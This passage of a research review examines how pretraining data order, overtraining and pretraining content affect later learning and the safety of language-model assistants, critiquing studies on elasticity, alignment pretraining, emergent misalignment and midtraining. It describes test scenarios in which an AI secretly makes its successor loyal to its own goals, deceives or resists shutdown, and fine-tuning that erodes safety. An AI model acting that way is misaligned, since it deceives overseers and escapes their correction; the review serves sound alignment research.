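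A small experiment suggests that text models may not follow the same pattern across layers. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, trained a two-layer GPT-2 on English and then on German, and compared its activations for English sentences before and after the German training. Cosine similarity was 0.76 in the first layer and 0.86 in the second, but −0.13 in the embedding step. This was a single run with only 70 updates on English and 20 test sentences, and cosine similarity can't distinguish lost content from a general shift in the activations. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that the early layers of a speech model process acoustic patterns that many languages share, whereas a text model begins by looking up tokens, and German and English have fewer of those in common.

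## The order of pretraining data

Training on German left a trace in the speech model that made German easier to relearn. Order could matter in text models too, because developers usually begin pretraining with general text and add more code and mathematics later. Recent experiments test whether what a language model sees first affects how well it learns or keeps what comes afterwards. People often describe the results as the persistence of early training, but that phrase covers four different effects:

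| Effect | What happens later in training |
|---|---|
| Harder new learning | The model ends up worse on new data than it would have been after a different start |
| Better retention | A skill survives further training that would otherwise weaken it |
| A useful starting point | The model learns something new faster or better |
| Greater fragility | The same further training does more damage to what the model already knew |

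A model can forget its early training data completely and still learn new data less well because it was trained on the early data first. Evidence that a model has forgotten its early data is therefore not evidence that the data no longer affects its ability to learn.

### Primacy bias

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use the term primacy bias for early data that make later data harder to learn. They compare two training runs. In the target-first run, the model trains from the beginning on the data it will face in the test. In the other run, it trains on something else first. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data. For a model with $N$ weights, primacy sensitivity is the gap in target loss that remains however long the second phase lasts:

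$$\Delta(N) = \lim_{t \to \infty}\left[\ell_{\text{other first}}(t) - \ell_{\text{target first}}(t)\right]$$

In practice, they stop when performance on the target data levels off.

The first experiments used small networks that classify pictures of digits, clothes and Japanese characters. In some runs, the networks first spent 30,000 updates learning random labels for the pictures. All the networks then trained for 120,000 updates, three-quarters of them on correct labels and the rest on a new set of random ones. The narrowest networks that started on random labels never caught up with those that didn't. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider and almost vanished in the widest. Networks of every width had largely lost the original random labels by the end, so the early training did harm even though little of it showed in their answers.

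To find out how wide networks avoid the harm, Harwani and Zheng compared the units most active on the randomly labelled pictures after the first phase (set $A$) with those most active on the target task at the end (set $B$):

$$R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each set has ten units and they share five, $R$ is 5/15, or about 0.33. The overlap generally fell as the networks widened, roughly as the gap did, although with the strictest cut-offs it rose again in larger networks. Harwani and Zheng infer that a wide network can learn the new task with new units, while a narrow one has to reuse old ones. This is plausible, but both phases use the same kind of pictures, so a unit that detects a common pen stroke would be active in both regardless. Harwani and Zheng also didn't reset the shared units to see whether the gap would close.

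The language models had 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion weights. The first half of training used either English or one of four other kinds of data: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was 75% English and 25% the other data. At all three sizes, the models that began with other data had a higher final loss on English than those that began with English.

If width protects small networks, a model with a billion weights might be expected to show little primacy bias. Harwani and Zheng argue that size matters relative to the task. In their account, the image networks had the same task at every width, whereas the language models got more data as they grew and so remained short of capacity. Their own figures make this hard to accept, because the largest language model had the most capacity for its data. The models were trained on text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time.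 The smallest was trained on about 2.9 bytes per weight and the largest on only 1.4, far below the common rule of 20 tokens per weight. The largest model may instead have been trained on too little English.

The schedules also differ in how much English they contain. The table includes Exposure Therapy, the remedy that Harwani and Zheng propose, which replaces a random 30% of all updates with English from a small fixed sample:

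| Schedule | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other data first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other data first, with exposure | 30% | 82.5% | 56.3% |

Exposure reduced the English loss for all four kinds of other data without adding any training steps. But it also gave the models 50% more English, so the improvement may not come from seeing English early. Exposure also lowered the loss on a test with equal parts English and other data, but its training data was the closest to an equal mix of the three schedules. A better control would keep the total amount of English fixed and change only when it appears in training.

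Harwani and Zheng also tried the more usual order, with English first and the specialised data second, and exposure generally still helped. But in 100-million-weight models whose second phase contained no English, exposure made little difference to the final loss on code or mathematics. It still helped with German and Finnish, which they suggest share less reusable structure with English.

### The same texts in a different order

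Sorting a fixed set of texts changes their order without changing how much of each text a model is trained on. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. They trained models with 14 to 410 million weights in all four orders, and a model with 1 billion weights in two.

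In the smallest models, statistics of the weights passed through the same sequence of phases regardless of data order, but the time spent in each phase varied. Order mattered most in models with up to 160 million weights. Their output matrices deteriorated late in training when the data was in random order, and sorting the data largely prevented this. The difference had nearly disappeared at 410 million weights. Some effects on grammar were large but inconsistent. Sorting by verb variety raised scores on one test of "wh-" questions by about 9 points on average, but did not help at 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered scores on a test of phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points on average.

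These results suggest that order matters less in larger models, at least for orders like these, which changed the mixture of sources during training but did not hold back all the English until halfway through. Because sorting moved code, web pages and scientific abstracts to different points in the run, the results can't isolate the effect of language difficulty.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, asked which data matter at which stage without changing the order. They scored an update by how much closer it moved the weights $\theta_t$ to the final weights $\theta^*$:

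$$c_t = \lVert\theta^* - \theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta^* - \theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

An update that reduced the distance from 10 to 9.9 would score 1.99, the drop in squared distance. Dividing each update among its examples gave estimates of how much individual texts contributed in 18 Pythia training runs.

Among the high-scoring texts, those about literature were relatively more prominent early in training, and those about science and computing became more prominent later. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the average contribution was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000, so the earliest data did not move this model the most towards its final weights. But the score describes the path training took and doesn't show what would happen if the science texts came first. It also depends on the chosen endpoint, and the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently when Nishida and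 colleagues instead measured the effect on loss in particular subjects.

### Loss of plasticity in language models

Long training can also make new learning harder, whatever data came first. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese was new to the model each time.

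The models with 5 and 12 million weights (not counting the embedding table) became slower at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. An 83-million-weight model began to get worse only after the seventh cycle, after reading 280 billion tokens. The largest model, with 314 million weights, improved by more than 1.5% before it also began to decline. The other languages had evidently provided a useful starting point for Vietnamese before the decline, so the same training can help new learning at first and hinder it later.

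Larger models trained on more tokens before they began to decline, but the number grew less than proportionally with model size. The 83-million-weight model began to decline after about 3,400 tokens per weight, compared with the roughly 1,900 Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. If the trend continues beyond the sizes tested, still larger models would begin to decline at fewer tokens per weight.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline when they mixed the languages throughout, so abrupt changes of language are not necessary to cause it. Warming the learning rate up again for each language did not help, although restarting the rate had repaired most of the damage from blurred pictures. They found several changes that accompany the decline, including growing weights and inactive units, but no single cause.

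### Starting with abstract data

A short first phase of training can also help when its data contain no language. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", the stack holds A and C. They then pretrained the models as usual on English web text and fine-tuned them on questions that require several linked facts.

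The stack phase added only about 1% more training tokens. It raised a 135-million-weight model's score on MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four steps, by 3.9 points out of 100, although the model was no better at predicting ordinary text. The gains came mostly on questions in which each step depends on the previous answer. Scores on questions that compare separate facts did not improve consistently.

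To test whether any simple exercise would help, Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, so B and C remain after the same operations. Models that started with the queue did worse on the questions than models with no abstract phase. In a separate test on artificial reasoning problems, random weights with the same average size and spread as the stack-trained ones gave only a small benefit. The scale of the weights, which had helped the medical-image networks, therefore explained little of the benefit here.

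The gain was largest when the stack phase came first, smaller when it interrupted language pretraining, and absent when it came afterwards. It persisted at every checkpoint tested during 2.7 billion tokens of language training. This is good evidence that an early phase can have a lasting benefit, but the late phase is at a disadvantage because training on symbols after English may damage the model's English just before fine-tuning. Consistent with this, models given the stack phase last did worse on the artificial problems than models that never had it.

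### Mixing later data into pretraining

A developer who releases a post-trained model wants its skills, including safe behaviour, to survive when a customer fine-tunes it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether introducing the post-training data earlier helps. In their main example, a model with 135 million weights was trained on general web text, then on texts about music, and finally on texts about chemistry. Some versions were also trained on part of the music data during pretraining.

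After the music stage, all the versions predicted music texts about equally well. After the chemistry stage, those with more early exposure had forgotten less. A test of skill straight after post-training would not have shown this difference.

The versions with early exposure had also been trained on some of the music data more often, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one pass through that data in total. Saving all the music for the dedicated stage gave the best result immediately after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best result after the later training on chemistry. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on extra passes through the data. The primacy experiments lack this kind of control.

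Feng and colleagues explain it with a two-layer linear network and three groups of features. Invariant features have the same strength in all three stages. Inconsistent features are also shared, but each stage needs them at a different strength. Specialised features are active only in the post-training data. For a single feature with input $x$ and correct strength $\sigma$, the network computes $w_1 w_2 x$, and gradient descent changes the first weight by

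$$\Delta w_1 \propto (\sigma - w_1 w_2)\,w_2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$$

The rule for $w_2$ is the same with $w_1$ in place of $w_2$.

Without early exposure to music, the specialised music features have no input during pretraining, so their weights stay at zero. When music data is introduced, their update is still zero because $w_2$ is zero. The network can then fit the music only by changing the inconsistent features, and fine-tuning on chemistry changes them back. With early exposure, pretraining builds up the specialised features. Fine-tuning does not change them because chemistry gives them no input, so $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ is zero.

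The mechanism is clear in the model partly because of the model's assumptions. Weights that are tiny instead of exactly zero would grow if post-training lasted long enough, and real texts about chemistry surely activate some of the features that music uses. Feng and colleagues also didn't look for specialised features inside their language models, so the theory doesn't show which layers would hold them.

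The result held in most of their tests at 1 billion weights. The exception was FLAN, a collection of instructions, where early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the instructions and learning the next task. Early exposure to a newer instruction set did improve it. They also fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 on chemistry and compared instruction examples on which it had performed equally well beforehand. It forgot roughly a quarter as much on examples that were already familiar to the base model. This comparison is only correlational, since familiar examples may differ in other ways.

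Feng and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 result in which including the fine-tuning data in pretraining improved performance on that data immediately, not only after a further stage of training. Repetition may explain the difference, since the earlier work repeated a small dataset many times, while Feng and colleagues included the post-training data at most once during pretraining.

### Overtraining

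More pretraining can also make a model easier to damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on general benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version. The tuned 3-trillion-token version was roughly level with one pretrained on half as many tokens. The 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

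Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more a change of a given size harms it. They tested this by adding random noise to the weights of small models pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The same noise did more harm to models with more pretraining. With enough noise, the loss fell as pretraining grew longer and then rose.

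In a linear network, each newly learned feature brings a benefit and a cost. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of the $n$th feature, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Learning the feature changes the loss after noise by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the extra harm from noise in the feature's weights, and the second is the error that the feature removes. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.24, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network learns strong features first, so additional pretraining eventually adds only features that raise the loss.

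Researchers disagree about whether this is loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count it as an example. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue almost the opposite, that overtrained models are more plastic and so both learn and forget more readily. The results of Springer and colleagues partly support each view. After instruction tuning, the overtrained model was worse at both the new task and the old ones. But when they trained the model to handle pictures, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill, even though the model lost more of its old ones.

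Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining. As the steps get smaller, the model can settle where the loss rises more steeply around its weights, so later changes do more harm. In four models with about a billion weights each, fine-tuning with smaller steps preserved more of the old skills at the same fine-tuning loss. Differences in the final learning rate can't fully explain the fragility, because the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained all ended at a rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens.

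Longer pretraining can also make the outcome of fine-tuning less predictable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that small disturbances during fine-tuning led to more divergent solutions in language models that were pretrained longer, whereas longer pretraining made small vision models more stable.

The damage also depends on how abruptly the data change. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtraining did less harm to OLMo-1B when fine-tuning moved gradually from the pretraining objective to the instructions. Mixing in some pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also helped, so a checkpoint's fragility depends partly on how developers train it next.

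## Pretraining content and the later behaviour of assistants

Pretraining text includes a great deal about harmful acts and about AI systems, so it could affect how an assistant behaves as well as what it knows. Post-training uses far less data to make the model helpful and safe. If tendencies from pretraining are hard to change in post-training, an assistant's good behaviour may be easily lost, but developers could also use pretraining to instil good tendencies that last. Experiments show that pretraining content can still influence a model after post-training, though a little contrary fine-tuning can override that influence. The experiments don't show that content from early in training has more influence than later content.

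### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that an aligned model tends to move back towards its pretrained behaviour when further fine-tuning disturbs it. Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits. If the model gave a token probability $p$, the token takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the compressed text.

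The next step is more questionable. Ji and colleagues treat a model that has gone through pretraining and alignment as if it compressed all of its training data in a single pool. If dataset $D_i$ gives a text $x$ the probability $p_i(x)$, the pool gives it

$$p_{\text{pool}}(x) = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i(x)}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of the dataset. The largest dataset dominates this average.

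Ji and colleagues then add a small third dataset to represent later fine-tuning, and calculate how it changes the model's fit to the other two. The calculation depends on how each dataset spreads its probability over possible texts. They assume a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts have a large share and most have very little, with the same parameters for every dataset. They call this assumption their main theoretical limitation. It is a strong assumption, since a collection of polite answers may well be less varied than the web.

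Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ the new data, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two. The theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". With a trillion tokens of pretraining and a billion of alignment, $k$ is 1,000, so new data would change the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more.

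The theorem accounts for the amount of data but not its order. Suppose refusals make up 10% of the replies to harmful requests in the pretraining data and 90% in the alignment data, and the pretraining data contain 1,000 times as many such replies. Pooling the two datasets gives refusals a probability of 10.08%. A real assistant refuses far more often because its alignment training came last, so the pooled data poorly describe the model that is supposed to spring back.

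The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length, so it rises when compression improves, yet they interpret the rise they prove as damage. Taken literally, the theorem implies that new data improves the fit to both old datasets. Elasticity is better treated as a hypothesis to test experimentally than as a proven property of language models.

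### Resistance and rebound

In one of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for resistance to alignment. They fine-tuned three Llama models on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved each model after one third, two thirds and all of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones (forward), and later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones (backward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096.

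The agreement is impressive, but the two directions use different texts. If the later checkpoints produce answers that are harder to predict, any model trained on them will have a higher loss. Training one outside model on both sets would have shown how much of the gap comes from the texts. The comparison also covers only changes between stages of fine-tuning, not a return to the pretrained state.

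In the rebound experiment, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The same was done with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but they lost their safety faster during it and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

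Unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so a fall in safety doesn't by itself show that a model is returning to its earlier behaviour. Larger models may simply learn faster from a few examples. The faster fall after longer pretraining also resembles the progressive sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found with random noise, which can occur without a tendency to change in any particular direction. These explanations account less well for why the models with the most safe training ended up the least safe. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on negative reviews and then on positive ones, so it isn't specific to alignment.

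In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether harmless fine-tuning moves an assistant towards its pretrained version. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instructions, choosing either the examples with the largest gradients (those that call for the biggest changes to the weights) or examples with medium gradients. The table gives the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and each older version.

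| Examples used | Divergence from the pretrained model | Divergence from the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, although it stayed much closer to its aligned version throughout. Bach and colleagues also found that in parts of the last layer, large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones slightly more than medium gradients did. This was not the case in the middle layers.

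This is better evidence for elasticity than a falling safety score, but the return towards the pretrained model may have little to do with values. The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with short answers, which differ from an assistant's wordy style, so some of the return may be a change in the form of the answers.

### Documents about AI behaviour

Changing the pretraining data is a more direct way to find out whether dispositions survive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly if their training text describes AI systems that behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed in their training text about AI. One had the ordinary mixture. For another, a keyword filter removed about 9% of the pretraining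 data, including most text about AI and a good deal of other text. Two more had the ordinary mixture plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned. They based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and produced thousands of synthetic documents for each. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and produced no synthetic documents for them.

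On the article questions, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with documents about good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But both sets cover similar risks in the same format. How closely the documents resemble the test seems to matter a great deal, since fictional stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well.

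A model that answers at random would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% may therefore mean that it had little preference either way, rather than a strong tendency to misbehave learned from web text. The same applies to the 51% scored by the model whose training included documents about bad behaviour throughout.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. After this, with a system prompt (a standing instruction) asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time compared with 34%.

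However, little of the post-training was aimed at removing the effect of pretraining. Its safety data dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test is about deception, power and resistance to shutdown. The speech model's trace of German may have survived French training for a similar reason.

Models can do well on this test without such documents. OLMo 2 7B, which had none of the synthetic documents, scored 7.7% with the same system prompt. GPT-5.2, a far more capable assistant, scored below 1%. Each question requires a single choice and involves no long tasks or tools, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are well behind the frontier. An improvement from 34% to 9% in a small model with light post-training is therefore weak evidence of what the documents would add to a leading assistant.

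### Good and bad examples at different times

To find out when the documents work best, Tice and colleagues also trained models that received them only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training. Each of these models received about 500 million synthetic tokens, while the models given the documents throughout received 5.5 billion. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions.

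| Synthetic documents | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, prompt for good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Good behaviour, at the end only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
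| Bad behaviour, at the end only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

Good examples at the end worked nearly as well after post-training as good examples throughout, with about a tenth of the synthetic data. This counts against the view that a disposition has to be in place early to last. Without a system prompt, however, the model with good examples throughout kept 61% of its advantage over the ordinary model after post-training, compared with 45% for the model that received them at the end. This difference favours early exposure, but the first model was also trained on about ten times as many good examples.

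The version with good examples in midtraining did worse than both, which no simple rule about timing explains. The density of synthetic documents may matter, since they made up about 1% of the midtraining data but half of the final billion tokens. The final stage also raised the learning rate after it had fallen to zero, so these models differed in more than when the documents were introduced.

The results for bad examples are stranger. The post-trained model was less misaligned than the ordinary one when it was given bad examples throughout training, but more misaligned when it was given them late. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help a model represent it clearly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. That is possible, but the model given bad examples throughout had already become less misaligned at the start of midtraining,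 while it was still being trained on them, and the researchers could not explain why. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Whatever the explanation, if early learning simply persisted, the model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining would have ended up worse than the ordinary model, not better.

Tice and colleagues also looked for the rebound that elasticity predicts. They fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of harmless Python programs and multiple-choice questions. A rebound would have moved the models' scores towards those of their base versions, but the scores generally stayed where post-training had left them, whatever the pretraining mixture. This suggests that further training alone isn't enough to bring old dispositions back. It doesn't refute every form of elasticity, because Ji and colleagues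 used examples of the opposite behaviour and Tice and colleagues did not.

### Starting safety data early or late

Safety training also involves recognising harmful requests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and continuing it to the end. Before the safety data was introduced, the models trained only on safe text, and a fourth group did so throughout. The safety data included harmful web texts rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. For one set of models, the researchers also inserted a special warning token at random positions in harmful texts.

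The best starting point depended on how the model produced its answers. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely. Sam and colleagues compared this with SafeBeam, which develops ten possible answers in parallel and repeatedly discards the half most likely to produce the warning token next.

With ordinary sampling, the base models that started on safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and those trained only on safe text were the least safe. With SafeBeam, the models that started on safety data at the beginning of training were the safest. The best starting time differed between the two methods in the same way after instruction tuning.

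Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which contains nothing about safety but can still weaken it. With SafeBeam, the models that had safety data from the beginning remained the safest. With ordinary sampling, models that first received safety data after about 20% of training did best, and those that had it from the beginning also did well. Models that started at 60% had looked good before this fine-tuning, so testing only the base models would have been a poor guide to which safety training lasts.

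It is easy to explain why SafeBeam works better with an early start, because it relies on the warning token and the models that started early had the most practice with it. It is harder to explain why waiting helps in ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety.

Starting earlier also means more safety data. A model that starts at the beginning of pretraining trains on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts 60% of the way through trains on it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. But there could be a best amount as well as a best time to start. No model received safety data only early in pretraining, which would have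 been the clearest test of whether early learning lasts through the rest of it.

Linear probes showed a more consistent pattern. The earlier in training the safety data began, the better a probe could separate safe from harmful web texts, especially when the data included the warning token. The first and middle layers showed a similar trend, but the separation was greatest in the final layer.

One would also expect the warning token to matter in the final layer, because a model has to predict it whenever a text is harmful. The clean separation there may reflect this task more than a deeper understanding of harm. Despite that separation, the models with the earliest start were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

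### Content the model never learned

O'Brien and others (2025) filtered documents on selected dangerous topics out of the pretraining data so that the model never acquired the knowledge. An assistant that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds, and later fine-tuning may bring it out. If the model never learned the material, anyone who wants the ability has to supply the missing information. This makes filtering one of the stronger reasons to intervene early, although it protects by keeping knowledge out of the model rather than by instilling a lasting disposition.

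Dispositions are harder to remove by filtering. The models that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise harm. Tice and colleagues reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% by removing text about AI, but adding examples of good behaviour to unfiltered text reduced it to 9%. Filtering the text as well lowered the rate to 4% in the base model, but most of the extra benefit disappeared after post-training. Their examples often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A model can't learn to do this from text that never mentions the action.

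### Narrow training with broad effects

None of the pretraining mixtures tested by Tice and colleagues consistently reduced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as dangerous medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about sport, and all four became broadly misaligned. For example, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI systems recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

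Pretraining may still influence how far the misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, and labelled one of them misaligned. They pretrained small models with different shares of the misaligned answer, aligned them to the other, and then retrained them on the misaligned answer in one subject area. As the misaligned answer's share in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other areas grew from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task. On the easiest task it stayed between 15% and 18%. Neither answer is harmful, so the experiment shows how answers learned in pretraining can affect later generalisation, but it doesn't test for effects specific to harmful content.

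A correlation in ordinary language models is weak evidence for the same conclusion. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares the alignment of models' answers to the same questions before and after narrow fine-tuning. On two large sets of questions, 60% to 85% of the misaligned models had scores that correlated significantly with those of their pretrained versions. However, the larger set has 1,414 questions, so a correlation of only 0.07 is significant at the 1% level used. Askin and colleagues also found that some questions leave more room for a harmful answer than others, which would produce a correlation even if the model had kept nothing from pretraining.

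Restoring a model's alignment is often easier than corrupting it. Askin and colleagues found that aligned examples from almost any subject and task brought misaligned models close to normal. They suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may be part of the reason. That would be a kind of savings, like the speech model's faster relearning of German, but showing it would require a comparison with models that never had the safety training.

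### When fine-tuning disagrees

Midtraining costs far less to repeat than pretraining, so developers have begun to use it to train models on documents about how an assistant should behave. This training can change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

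How long this influence lasts is less certain. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes documents that raised a model's score for compassion towards animals to 77%, compared with 40% for instruction tuning, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extends the work of Tice and colleagues to larger models and to post-training for reasoning. One summary of its results reports that the effects tend to disappear, while another reports that they persist on multiple-choice questions and in some conversations, but not reliably in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

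Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when fine-tuning contradicts the documents. The models assign ships' crews to trading jobs. The researchers trained one group of models on 190 million tokens about a charter that allocates jobs by fairness rules and never mentions cost. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive, following the charter or minimising cost. When the two motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time.

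Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen, contrary to the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter just 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a similar but smaller effect. A model trained on text about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter. Most of these results come from a single training run in an invented setting. Still, they help explain why the effect of the good examples in Tice and colleagues' work lasted, since the post-training there contained little that contradicted them.

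The documents still affected what the model said in conversation. It recited and endorsed the charter about as often after the conflicting examples as before. Something similar happened when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a reasoning version of Gemma 4. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and used it to narrow down the crews, but then chose the cheapest one.

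## Training or steering only some of the layers

If further training has given a network an unwanted behavior, the obvious remedy is to find the layers responsible and change only those. Experiments show that changing a few layers can work better than changing all of them. But the best layers to change are often not the ones where a probe detects a feature most easily, or the ones that ordinary fine-tuning changes most.

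### One block of an image classifier

The standard way to adapt an image classifier is to keep its early layers and retrain the last few. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) also tried the reverse in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained residual networks on a large dataset, then fine-tuned either every layer or only one block of neighbouring layers on 400 to 5,000 labelled pictures from a changed version of that dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new pictures from the changed version.

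| What changed | Dataset | All layers tuned | Best single part tuned | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, fog, blur and similar damage | CIFAR-10-C | 79.9 | 82.8 | first block |
| The same | ImageNet-C | 50.7 | 51.6 | first block |
| New subgroups within each class | Living-17 | 92.8 | 93.2 | a middle block |
| The same | Entity-30 | 79.3 | 81.2 | a middle block |
| Class labels renumbered | CIFAR-Flip | 85.9 | 93.8 | last layer |
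| A misleading cue no longer works | Waterbirds | 88.0 | 89.9 | last layer |
| The same | CelebA | 82.2 | 86.2 | last layer |

Lee and colleagues used held-out images to choose the best part to tune, so they made four or five attempts at tuning a single part for every attempt at tuning all the layers. That could explain the single part's 0.4-point advantage on Living-17, which is within the margin of error, but not its 7.9-point advantage on CIFAR-Flip.

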